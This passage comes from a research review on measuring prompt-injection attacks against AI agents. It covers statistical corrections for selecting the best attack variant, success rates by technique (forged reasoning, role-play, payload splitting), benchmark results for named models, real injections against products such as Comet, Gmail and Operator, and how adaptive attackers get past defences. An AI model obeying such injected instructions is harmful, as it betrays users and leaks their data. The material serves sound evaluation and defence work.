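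The test pages should also be new, because a variant may be especially suited to the pages used to select it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes a procedure for social scientists who use prompts to label texts. Researchers divide the labelled texts into three parts. They use 10–20% to write and revise prompts freely, then freeze the list of candidates. They compare the candidates on another 40–60% and may not change any prompt after seeing the results. They use the remaining 20–30% to calculate the published figure. If the model's answers vary between runs, the guide recommends repeating the runs and averaging the results.

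The same division works for injections. With 100 pages, an evaluator could use 15 to write variants, 55 to choose among them and 30 to test the winner.

Testing an injection on new tasks is stronger evidence that it generalises when those tasks differ more from the ones used to optimise it. *ObliInjection* (2025), which attacks agents that combine text from several sources, optimised its injected passages on 10 tasks from each dataset and tested them on the other 90. The passages succeeded 97.1% of the time on Amazon reviews, 97.6% on news articles and 96.1% on a question-answering set, averaged over the target models. They seem to have overfitted little to the particular tasks, but the new tasks came from the same datasets. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) set a harder test by optimising general-purpose injections on 18 pairs of user and attacker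 tasks from office, banking and Slack environments and keeping a travel environment entirely for testing.

The same study ran each injection six times on the original model, then took only injections that had succeeded at least once and tried them on seven other models. This is a sensible way to test whether working attacks carry over, but the resulting rate doesn't measure how often the method would succeed on a new model, because it excludes injections that failed on the original. Six runs is also a small number for deciding which injections work, since one with a true success rate of 10% has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once.

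### Leave-one-model-out selection

Testing on held-out models avoids rewarding a variant for fitting the models used to select it, but setting several models aside leaves fewer for selection. Leave-one-model-out selection uses every model for both selection and testing. Suppose the evaluator has ten models and the same 20 variants as in the earlier example. They average each variant's success rate over the first nine models, pick the best variant, and record its rate on the tenth. They then repeat the process, leaving out a different model each time, until each model has been held out once.

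In that example, the variant effect had a standard deviation of 5 points and the variant-by-model effect had one of 10 points. A variant's average over nine models therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2 + 10^2/9} \approx 6.0$ points. The winner scores about 41% on the nine models used to select it and about 38% on the one left out.

The rotation needs no new trials, because the scores on the left-out model had no influence on the choice. Different rounds may pick different variants, so the 38% measures how well this selection method works on a new model. If the evaluator publishes the variant that scores best across all ten models, they have no model left to test it on, but 38% is a reasonable forecast.

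The evaluator should report this rate beside the rate for each model's own best variant, which averages about 51% in the example if sampling noise is negligible.

The scores used to pick each model's best variant can't also be used to report that variant's success rate. With 20 trials per variant, the chosen variant would score about 58% in those trials but closer to 45% on a retest. Its true rate is below 51% because noisy scores sometimes lead the evaluator to pick the wrong variant. Leave-one-model-out selection is less affected because it averages over nine models, and its rate would fall only from 38% to 37%.

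Related models weaken the test, as the earlier calculation for one developer's models showed, so when the list includes several models from one developer, the evaluator should leave them all out together. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* attributes transfer to similarities in how models represent text internally, so models from different developers may not be fully independent either.

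### Comparing models

A ranking of models is fair only if the choice of variant doesn't favour any of them. One way to ensure this is to choose the variant without testing it on any of the ranked models. The other is to search separately on each model with the same budget, then retest the best variant from each search. An equal budget means the same number of queries, the same attacker model and the same stopping rule.

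Even a variant chosen elsewhere will, by chance, suit some models better than others. In the example, the difference between two equally vulnerable models' rates on a single variant has a standard deviation of 14 points. Averaging over all 20 variants reduces this to about 3 points, so comparing models on the whole pool is better if the evaluator wrote the pool without testing it on any of those models. Leave-one-model-out rates are less suitable for ranking models, because different models may face different variants.

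The judge's errors can also favour some models over others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two different judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual style of safe response as harmful. They recommend publishing the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method.

Finally, ranking models by score creates another winner's curse. Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inference for Losers* that in league tables built from estimates, the top scores tend to be too high and the bottom scores too low. A table of attack success rates will therefore tend to make the most robust model look too robust and the most vulnerable one too vulnerable, and the remedy is again to retest both.

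### Corrections when no data can be held back

Sometimes an evaluator can't run fresh trials, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model or because only the scores from someone else's search survive. Statistical corrections can then adjust for some of the luck in the best variant's score. But they can't show how well that variant would do on other models unless the data cover enough models to show how much its success varies.

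Resampling can estimate how much choosing the best-scoring variant overstates its score. The evaluator draws a new set of trials at random, with replacement, from the recorded ones, picks the variant that scores best in the new set, and subtracts that variant's score in the original data from its score in the new set. The average difference over many repetitions estimates the overstatement. The evaluator must pick the winner again in every repetition, because resampling only the original winner's trials leaves the bias in place.

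This correction tends to be too small when the variants are similarly effective. For the 20 equally good variants with 20 trials each, the real overstatement is 19 points, but resampling would estimate only about 13, because it treats the chance differences in the original scores as real. Resampling also can't replay a search in which an attacker model wrote new variants in response to the scores, because different scores would have led to variants that were never written.

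**Shrinkage** pulls each score towards the average. If $x$ is a variant's observed rate, $\bar x$ the average over all variants, $s$ the standard deviation of the true rates and $e$ the sampling error, the corrected rate is

$$\hat R = \bar x + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(x - \bar x).$$

With $s$ at 5 points and $e$ at about 10, the fraction is roughly one fifth. If the average is 30%, a winning score of 51% shrinks to about 34%, which matches the expected true rate calculated earlier. The evaluator can estimate $s^2$ by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the observed scores.

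A hierarchical model does the same for several sources of variation at once. It treats the effects of variants, models, tasks and variant-by-model pairings as draws from separate distributions, and estimates the spread of each. The UK's AI Security Institute built a framework called HiBayES for such models because it considers conventional analyses prone to overfitting evaluation data and unable to quantify uncertainty at every level. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies similar models to AI benchmarks to break down the variation in scores and estimate how hard each item is. For injections, the breakdown would show whether some variants work better across models in general or whether the best variant mainly depends on the model.

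The weakness of shrinkage is that it assumes a shape for the distribution of true rates, usually a normal curve. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023; journal version 2024) simulated choosing the neighbourhoods with the best prospects for children in 50 US areas. Shrinkage with a normal curve reduced the winner's curse but didn't remove it. Its intervals contained the true value as rarely as 1% of the time in some areas and just over 80% in others. Shrinkage could easily do badly on attack variants too. If 19 variants almost never work and one works often, assuming a normal curve will pull the estimated success rate of that one too far down.

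### Conditional and hybrid intervals

Andrews and colleagues offer a correction that assumes nothing about how the true rates are distributed. It uses the fact that the evaluator sees the winner's score only because it beat the runner-up's. Let $x$ be the winner's score, $L$ the runner-up's, $\sigma$ the standard error and $\mu$ the winner's unknown true rate. If scores are approximately normal, the chance of a score as high as $x$, given that it had to exceed $L$, is

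$$\Pr(X \ge x \mid X \ge L) = \frac{1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{L-\mu}{\sigma}\right)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The corrected estimate is the $\mu$ that makes this chance one half. The values of $\mu$ that make it 2.5% and 97.5% are the ends of a 95% interval, called a conditional interval because it remains valid given which variant won.

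Suppose a variant succeeds in 50% of 200 trials, so $\sigma$ is 3.5 points. If the runner-up scored 40%, the corrected estimate is still 50%, because the winner would almost certainly have won anyway. If the runner-up scored 48%, the estimate falls to 47%. If it scored 49.5%, one success fewer than the winner, the estimate falls to 33% and the lower end of the interval is below zero, which is impossible for a success rate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that near-ties can make these intervals infinitely long.

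The hybrid interval limits how wide the result can be. It starts with a wide projection interval, which has a high probability of covering all the candidates' true rates at once. It then applies the conditional method, assuming that the winner's true rate lies inside that interval. In this example, with 20 independent variants and the settings that Andrews and colleagues use, the hybrid interval would stay within 37% to 63%, however close the runner-up was. The tradeoff is that its guarantee holds on average across the possible winners, not for each one separately. Andrews and colleagues recommend it as the default.

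The choice of method made a large difference in their neighbourhood data. The table shows the estimated advantage of the selected neighbourhoods, in percentile points of a child's later income, averaged over the 50 areas.

| Method | Estimated advantage | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

A correction can also show that the winner's curse doesn't explain a failed replication. In a job-training experiment at 13 US sites, the San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500, but an attempt to copy its programme elsewhere failed. San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues concluded that luck in choosing the site couldn't explain the failure. If a winning variant fails on a new model, an evaluator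 could use the same reasoning to rule out sampling luck, and would then check whether the variant was fitted too closely to the models used to select it.

These intervals suit large samples better than small ones. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid method needs approximately normal scores and a known or estimable covariance, and that it never quite returns to the ordinary interval when the winner is clear. With 20 trials per variant, scores move in steps of 5 percentage points and exact ties are common, so the normal approximation is poor. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) obtains shorter intervals by adding randomness to the choice of winner. This method could apply to models at the top of a leaderboard, but an evaluator has to plan the randomness before choosing the winner.

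### A correction for adaptive benchmarking

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called SIREN for prompts that come out of an automatic search. It takes a middle course between setting aside one test set and correcting the winner's score afterwards, and works as follows:

1. Run the search on one set of tasks, then freeze a shortlist of the prompts it produced.
2. Take a separate pool of tasks and split it at random into two parts.
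3. Score every shortlisted prompt on one part and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for better scores.
4. Score the prompts on the other part and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.

To measure uncertainty, SIREN estimates how much each task contributed to the final figure through both the scores and the weights. It then randomly reweights the tasks thousands of times and records how the figure varies, which avoids rerunning the search. The same calculation gives intervals for several models and search budgets together, so an evaluator can compare two models at an equal budget.

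The weights are what make the mathematics work. A rule that simply takes the top prompt can switch abruptly when one score changes slightly, and the proof needs a rule that changes smoothly. Zhang and colleagues give prompt $k$, with score $s_k$, the weight

$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

A small $\tau$ puts nearly all the weight on the best prompt. In a simulation where other prompts performed nearly as well as the best one, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals fell as low as 89.8% when the rule selected only the top prompt, but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% when it used smooth weights.

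The main SIREN experiments set $\tau$ to 1, which is a poor choice for measuring attacks. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so the weights hardly differ. If one variant works 50% of the time and the other 19 work 30% of the time, the best one gets a weight of 6%, compared with 5% under equal weights, and the rate SIREN produces would be about 31%. That is close to the shortlist's average and far below the most dangerous variant's 50%. With $\tau$ at 0.05, the best variant would get 74% of the weight and the rate would be about 45%. However, a smaller $\tau$ also makes the method behave more like the abrupt rule and require a larger pool.

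Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on maths and law questions. When they compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the winner's score on the data used to choose it and 0.24 for SIREN. The paper's headline comparison shows a larger gap, with the winner's score 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average and SIREN within 0.2 points, because it measures both against the score of the weighted rule, which a deliberately chosen winner should exceed. Luck had little effect on the winner's score because there were over 1,000 evaluation questions and at most ten candidates. It has a much larger effect in an attack evaluation with 20 trials per variant.

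The guarantees also assume that the tasks in the pool are independent draws from the kind of tasks the prompt will later be used on, that the search did not use them, and that the pool is large compared with a fixed shortlist. The results are conditional on the one search that took place, so the intervals don't account for how much a second search might differ. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work. The guarantees don't extend to new models, because the method resamples tasks and keeps the models fixed. For injections, SIREN is therefore most useful when an evaluator has a frozen list of variants, hundreds of pages and a few models of interest.

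### Cost and too few models

An attack evaluator can usually keep all the selection trials and run new ones for the test, which avoids the usual objection that holding data back wastes it. The loss can be substantial when the data can't be easily extended. In simulations based on the job-training experiment, which had taken years and produced a fixed set of results, Andrews and colleagues found that choosing a site on half the data and evaluating it on the other half reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by over a quarter.

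Testing 20 variants on ten models, 20 times each, takes 4,000 trials. Retesting each model's best variant 200 times adds 2,000, and leave-one-model-out selection adds none. If trials are expensive, as they can be with agents that take many steps, the evaluator can drop weak variants early and save the money for the retest. Dropping variants early makes the selection scores harder to interpret, but it doesn't bias the retest, which uses fresh trials.

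A shortage of models is harder to overcome. If results from three held-out models have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the average across models in general is about plus or minus 25 points. With ten models, it is about plus or minus 7 points. Both intervals are calculated as if the results were independent, although leave-one-model-out rounds share most of their selection models. A hierarchical statistical model doesn't solve the problem, because three language models are too few to show how much models vary.

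An evaluator with three models should therefore make a smaller claim. They can choose variants on all three, retest on fresh trials and pages, and report a rate for each named model. To assess transfer, they can leave out one model at a time and publish the three results separately, without averaging them, since a reader might take the average as a forecast.

### What to report

Chouldechova and colleagues found that records from existing studies weren't detailed enough for the reanalysis they wanted, so they had to run new experiments. A report on role-override variants should give:

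- the score of every variant tested, including the seed prompt and the failures, with a log of individual trials (an evaluator can publish scores and withhold working attack text);
- the selection models and the held-out models, with their developers;
- the number of trials per variant during selection and in the final test, and which tasks or pages each stage used;
- the search budget for each model, including abandoned runs and any rewording of the goal by hand;
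- the judge, its exact rule for success and its error rates on each model, together with how the attempts were arranged, because Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the judge could drastically alter an attack's measured success rate, and that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks;
- the exact version of each target, attacker and judge model, with its settings and the dates of the runs, because, as Fang and colleagues warn, companies may change hosted models without notice.

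## How well do these attacks work on current models, and what lowers their success?

On the strongest models of 2026, a single injection usually fails. The lowest published success rate for an attacker with 15 tries is about 2%, while the rate on the weakest current models is over 90%. These rates come from mixed collections of attacks, so they don't isolate role overrides. Studies that compare kinds of injection by success rate rank persona prompts in the middle or near the bottom, and forged reasoning higher.

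### Role override and other kinds of injection

For *AttackEval*, Wang (2026) wrote 25 prompts for each of ten kinds of injection and tested them on an assistant meant to answer only questions about email. Role impersonation, which gives the model a new persona with no restrictions, got past a keyword filter 68% of the time, the second-highest rate of the ten kinds. It got past a filter that also looked for suspicious patterns 28% of the time, and past a filter that judged the text's intent 12% of the time, the lowest rate of the ten.

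In this study, an attack succeeds if its prompt passes the filter, whether or not a model would then have obeyed it, so every kind of attack scores 100% when there is no filter. The second filter contains patterns written to catch role-play phrases, so part of the fall in success is built into the test. An attacker model that rewrites prompts in response to failures would soon drop those phrases. Each kind of attack was tested with 25 prompts, so a 12% success rate means three got through, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4% to 30%.

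*AttackEval* concludes that role impersonation is effectively solved for the strongest models. It reports attack success rates on those models of 12% for role impersonation, 24% for direct orders to ignore instructions, and 76% for disguised text. But these rates are identical to the ones it gives for the intent filter, so they are not convincing as separate evidence about the models.

Its highest figures, for attacks that combine two kinds, are calculations. If the two kinds pass the filter with probabilities $P_A$ and $P_B$, Wang takes the combined rate to be

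$$P_A + P_B - P_A P_B + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an assumed bonus of 4 to 14 points. Disguised text (76%) and emotional manipulation (44%) give 87%, and a bonus of 11 points brings this to the reported 97.6%. Without the bonus, the formula gives the chance that at least one of two separate prompts gets through. A single prompt with both features has to survive the checks for both. If those checks were independent, the rate would be $0.76 \times 0.44$, or 33%, and combining the attacks would make them weaker.

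Korgul and colleagues report that role-play accounted for 16.2% of the 948 successes in the TRAP benchmark, where success means one click by a web agent. A method's share of successes depends on how often it was tried as well as how well it worked. Every method had 756 runs across the six models, so the counts can be converted to success rates.

| Method | Successes | Share of all successes | Success rate |
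|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 232 | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Ready-made reasoning steps | 226 | 23.8% | 29.9% |
| Many examples of compliance | 226 | 23.8% | 29.9% |
| Role-play or storytelling | 154 | 16.2% | 20.4% |
| Order to ignore instructions | 110 | 11.6% | 14.6% |

The categories overlap because the reasoning-steps method also included role-play. Injections that also appealed to authority succeeded in 24% of runs, about the same as the overall average of 25%.

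Details unrelated to the type of attack made a larger difference. In a controlled comparison on one email task, gpt-oss-120b clicked a planted button in 46% of runs and a planted hyperlink in 6%. On a calendar task, Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the injected text so that it mentioned the event the user had asked about, and successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210. They warn that these samples are small, and they chose the two most vulnerable tasks for the experiment.

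*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) studied direct injections by customers seeking a refund or another concession that company policy forbids. It tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 100 scripts across ten kinds of service. Role-play succeeded 12.3% of the time, the same rate as disguised text. Payload splitting, which breaks a request into innocent-looking parts and has the model put them together, had the highest success rate, at 26.2%.

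These percentages are the share of first replies that a language-model judge scored at least 4 out of 5 for compliance, statistically adjusted for the service, the model and the judge. The agents had no tools, so they could promise a refund but not pay one. The setting again mattered more than the technique. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against airline support and about 2% of the time against a second-hand marketplace. The weakest method scored 10.2%, but the paper describes it as instruction manipulation in one place and prompt leakage in another, so it is unclear what that number measures.

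In the 2026 contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attempts that forged the model's own reasoning succeeded most often, at 4.3%, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts. Attempts that told the agent to stop thinking critically came next at 4.1%, followed by those that used promises and threats at 4.0%. A language model labelled the strategies in each attempt, about four on average, and its labels don't separate role overrides cleanly. One example of a threat, for instance, is also a fake protocol that declares the agent's usual guidelines void.

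Each of these averages combines well-written and badly written prompts, so a category's place in the ranking depends partly on its author's skill.

### Published results for current models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, includes results on an indirect-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the contest. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

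| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

Gray Swan has since published its own results for newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rates, 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These results shouldn't be merged with the table, because Opus 5's 2.0% there is lower than the tracker's best score, so either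 the tracker left that model out or the test had changed.

Attack success rates for the same model can vary widely between tests. In the contest, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. When the organisers reran their collection of attacks that had worked on at least one model, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. In a third test, with attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong, the success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If all the goals were equally hard, the formula for repeated attempts would give 99% after 100 attempts, so some goals were probably much harder than others.

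Success also depends on the type of agent. VentureBeat reported figures from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, in which none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

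The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. Given sampling error alone, the true success rate in similar scenarios could be as high as about 2.3%, and other kinds of attack could succeed more often.

OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol fails a direct-injection benchmark six times less often than GPT-5.5, according to The Hacker News (2026). On Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses indirect attacks, the same two models are almost level, at 20.0% and 20.8%. The different type of attack may explain why the improvement is so much smaller there. Another possible reason is that OpenAI trained the newer model against an automated attacker, and the benefit may not extend to attacks from other sources.

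OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol show a similar gap. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections in an instruction-hierarchy test but 97.13% of indirect ones. If the 2.87% failure rate for indirect injections is per attempt, an attacker with 15 tries could succeed up to 35% of the time, so the 2.87% isn't comparable with the 2% for Opus 5.

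Developers also test their models in different ways. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 on four kinds of agent task, partly with Shade, an attacker model trained to find injections. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 on one kind, using known attacks. Google had published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3, and Meta used AgentDojo. Attacks from an existing library are an easier test than attacks written for the model being tested.

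None of these headline figures is a success rate for role overrides. The closest comes from tests with OpenAI's automated attacker, whose direct injections included forged reasoning. gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* reports that GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of those direct injections after training. The article calls forged reasoning a novel find, but people had used it in thousands of entries to Gray Swan's contest.

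### Injections against products in use

Researchers have shown that injections work on products people use. Korgul and colleagues list several cases from 2025. Instructions hidden in Reddit posts misled Perplexity's Comet browser, and invisible white text in an email manipulated Gemini in Gmail. The security researcher Johann Rehberger put an injection in a GitHub issue that led ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's web agent, to a site that extracted the user's private data. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an indirect injection extract data without the user doing anything.

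Each case shows only that such an attack is possible, not how often criminals attempt one, how often the attempts work, or how many are role overrides.

### Where each defence acts

Developers can intervene before the bread page reaches the model, when the application adds the page to the prompt, during the model's training, while the model reasons, and when it acts.

A **filter** inspects the page before the model reads it, and blocks the page or removes the suspicious part. One example is Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists among the company's defences. The same words can be an attack in one application and harmless in another. For example, an article about prompt injection might quote the passage demanding 4721, and a filter with no information about the task can't distinguish that quotation from an attack. Some newer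 detectors therefore check the model's hidden states for signs that it has drifted from its task.

**Marking the source** changes how the page enters the model. Microsoft's spotlighting marks untrusted input in the prompt itself. Two research methods, ISE and ASIDE, mark it in the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its tokens. Web authors control only the text of their page, so they can't forge this mark the way they could imitate a text tag. If role confusion is the problem, a stronger signal of this kind is the natural remedy. The gap in position numbers that Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested follows the same idea.

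**Training** changes how the source of a text affects what the model does after reading it. Wallace and colleagues began this with their instruction-hierarchy training in 2024, and OpenAI continued it in 2026 with *IH-Challenge*. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that follows the legitimate instruction over the one that follows the injection. PIPETTE adds attacks chosen for their variety.

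OpenAI has also trained a model, GPT-Red, to find new weaknesses because its latest models had saturated the usual robustness tests (*GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red learns by self-play, training at the same time as a group of defending models. As the defenders learn to resist one technique, it stops earning GPT-Red a reward, and GPT-Red has to look for another. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Human testers still have to cover attacks that use images or several turns of conversation.

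**Reasoning before answering** gives the model a chance to notice that an instruction came from the page. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared models at several reasoning levels on fixed injections. Low, medium and high reasoning reduced the share of injections obeyed by an average of 6.3, 9.1 and 12.6 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5.4 models improved most consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with low reasoning than with none, and high reasoning helped them a little. The direction of the average effect matches the Harvard students' claim about o3-mini, and the evidence is much better, but the study did not test attackers who adapt to a reasoning model.

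The last group of defences **limits what can happen** if the model obeys the page. PYMNTS cites Microsoft's FIDES, which uses information-flow control. In such a system, software labels each piece of data by how far it can be trusted and carries that label over to anything derived from it. A fixed rule then blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted data. An email assistant could summarise a stranger's message, but the message could not make the assistant forward the inbox, however convincing its wording.

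The guarantee covers only the actions that the rule restricts. The summariser is supposed to write a reply based on an untrusted page, so a rule about tools wouldn't stop it from printing 4721. A false summary can still harm a user who relies on it. Strict rules also block some legitimate work, such as paying an invoice using details from an email.

Dziemian and colleagues argue for these designs because training alone left every model in their contest vulnerable, and because some attack templates worked across several model families. Attackers in the contest could see the conversation and knew which action to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. At a rate of 0.5%, an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day could still fail regularly.

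### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can look perfect against attacks written before it existed. An adaptive attacker runs the search loop with the defence switched on and keeps the attacks that get through. Nasr and colleagues did this in October 2025 and defeated most of the published defences they tested. Dziemian and colleagues cite the work as evidence that adaptive attacks easily bypass defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. Zou likewise warns in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security.

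Success rates against SecAlign differed widely between fixed and adaptive attacks. Hermon and colleagues' fixed injections succeeded against the Llama 3.1 8B version only 0.7% of the time. Yin and colleagues' trained attacker, PISmith, succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-8B in 87% of single attempts. The tasks and goals also differed, so the entire gap can't be attributed to adaptation, but the 0.7% figure clearly understates what a determined attacker could achieve.

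*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports the same pattern in a current product. A commissioned test of Claude Code's automatic safety check found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Rehberger then tried a targeted attack on a small sample and succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time. Sampling error can't explain a difference of that size. The commissioned test didn't include an attack like his.

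A defence can be useful even if an adaptive attack can beat it. If a filter stops copied attacks, an attacker has to spend time and queries developing a new one, and an application may detect the repeated attempts. Developers can judge that benefit only if researchers report how many queries the attacker used. Dziemian and colleagues propose repeating their contest with new scenarios and models, since any fixed collection of attacks goes out of date.

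### What defences cost in legitimate text

An attack success rate counts a model as resisting an injection whether it handles the passage as part of its material or drops it. Either is fine for the summariser. But if the user asks for the bread page in French, a faithful translation includes the paragraph demanding 4721, so a model that leaves it out fails at the task even though it resisted the injection.

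Hermon and colleagues built a test, SecFid, in which the two behaviours produce different outputs. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a text, and the inserted passage asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the passage answers "California". A model that treats it as part of the text adds Stanford to the list, and a model that ignores it lists only the other universities. The test has 1,168 such cases, covering translation, editing, listing and counting.

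Security here means the share of cases in which the model doesn't obey the passage, and fidelity means the share in which it doesn't ignore the passage. None of the 48 combinations of model, reasoning level and defence scored highly on both. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. With the SecAlign defence, its security rose to 99.3% and its fidelity fell to 71.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% for security and 67.7% for fidelity, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.4% and 90.4%.

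The table shows how four defences affected Llama 3.1 8B. DefensiveTokens, the only one not yet described, adds a few specially trained tokens to the prompt. A model can both obey a passage and process it, so the same response can count in both columns.

| Defence | Obeyed the passage | Ignored it | Processed it as material |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
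| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens are almost equally secure, but they change the model's behavior in different ways. In the cases where the undefended model obeyed the injected instruction, the model with SecAlign processed the passage correctly 54.0% of the time and suppressed it 36.6% of the time. With DefensiveTokens, it processed the passage correctly 26.8% of the time and suppressed it 60.3% of the time.

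Fidelity is a generous measure because it doesn't count an incoherent answer or a refusal as ignoring the passage. ASIDE scored 75.3% on fidelity, slightly above SecAlign's 73.9%, but it processed the passage correctly in only 39.6% of cases. More than a third of its outputs matched neither the correct answer nor the answer with the passage left out. The last column is therefore a better guide to whether a defended model remains useful.

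Models obeyed plain questions 12.0% of the time, but 37.0% of the time when the text first falsely claimed that the original task was complete. Open orders to disregard earlier instructions more often led models to leave the passage out of the translation. This happened 27.8% of the time for one version and 29.6% for a version that combined several tricks. An obvious override may therefore harm a translation more by causing omissions than by getting the model to obey.

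An evaluator who measures obedience with a harmless target such as 4721 shouldn't assume that harmful instructions would succeed as often. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed almost 15% of SecFid's passages, most of which requested only a fact. When Hermon and colleagues ran 252 tasks with tools, where obeying meant calling a tool for the attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never obeyed. The two tests' models and tasks aren't matched, but developers have good reason to train hardest against harmful actions. Fidelity was still limited in the tool tasks, at 53.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 72.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

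How much suppression a developer should accept depends on the application. Suppose a passage is an attack with probability $\alpha$, obeying an attack costs $C_{\text{sec}}$, and dropping legitimate text costs $C_{\text{fid}}$. If the only choices are to keep the passage or drop it, dropping it has the lower expected cost when

$$\alpha > \frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}} + C_{\text{sec}}}.$$

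The threshold for dropping a passage is 1% for a payment agent, where a hijack might do 99 times as much harm as a lost sentence, and 99% for a translator, where the ratio is reversed. The calculation treats every kept passage as a risk, although a good model can keep a passage without obeying it.

Hermon and colleagues fine-tuned the SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B to prefer processing an injected passage to ignoring it, and ignoring it to obeying it. The training included no editing tasks, yet on the 273 editing cases correct processing rose from 43.2% to 80.6% and obedience fell from 1.1% to 0.7%. At least part of the trade-off therefore comes from defences that reward a model for avoiding the injected instruction but not for preserving the text. The 273 cases used fixed injections, so the experiment didn't test whether an adaptive attacker could more easily exploit a model that has learned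 to keep suspicious text.
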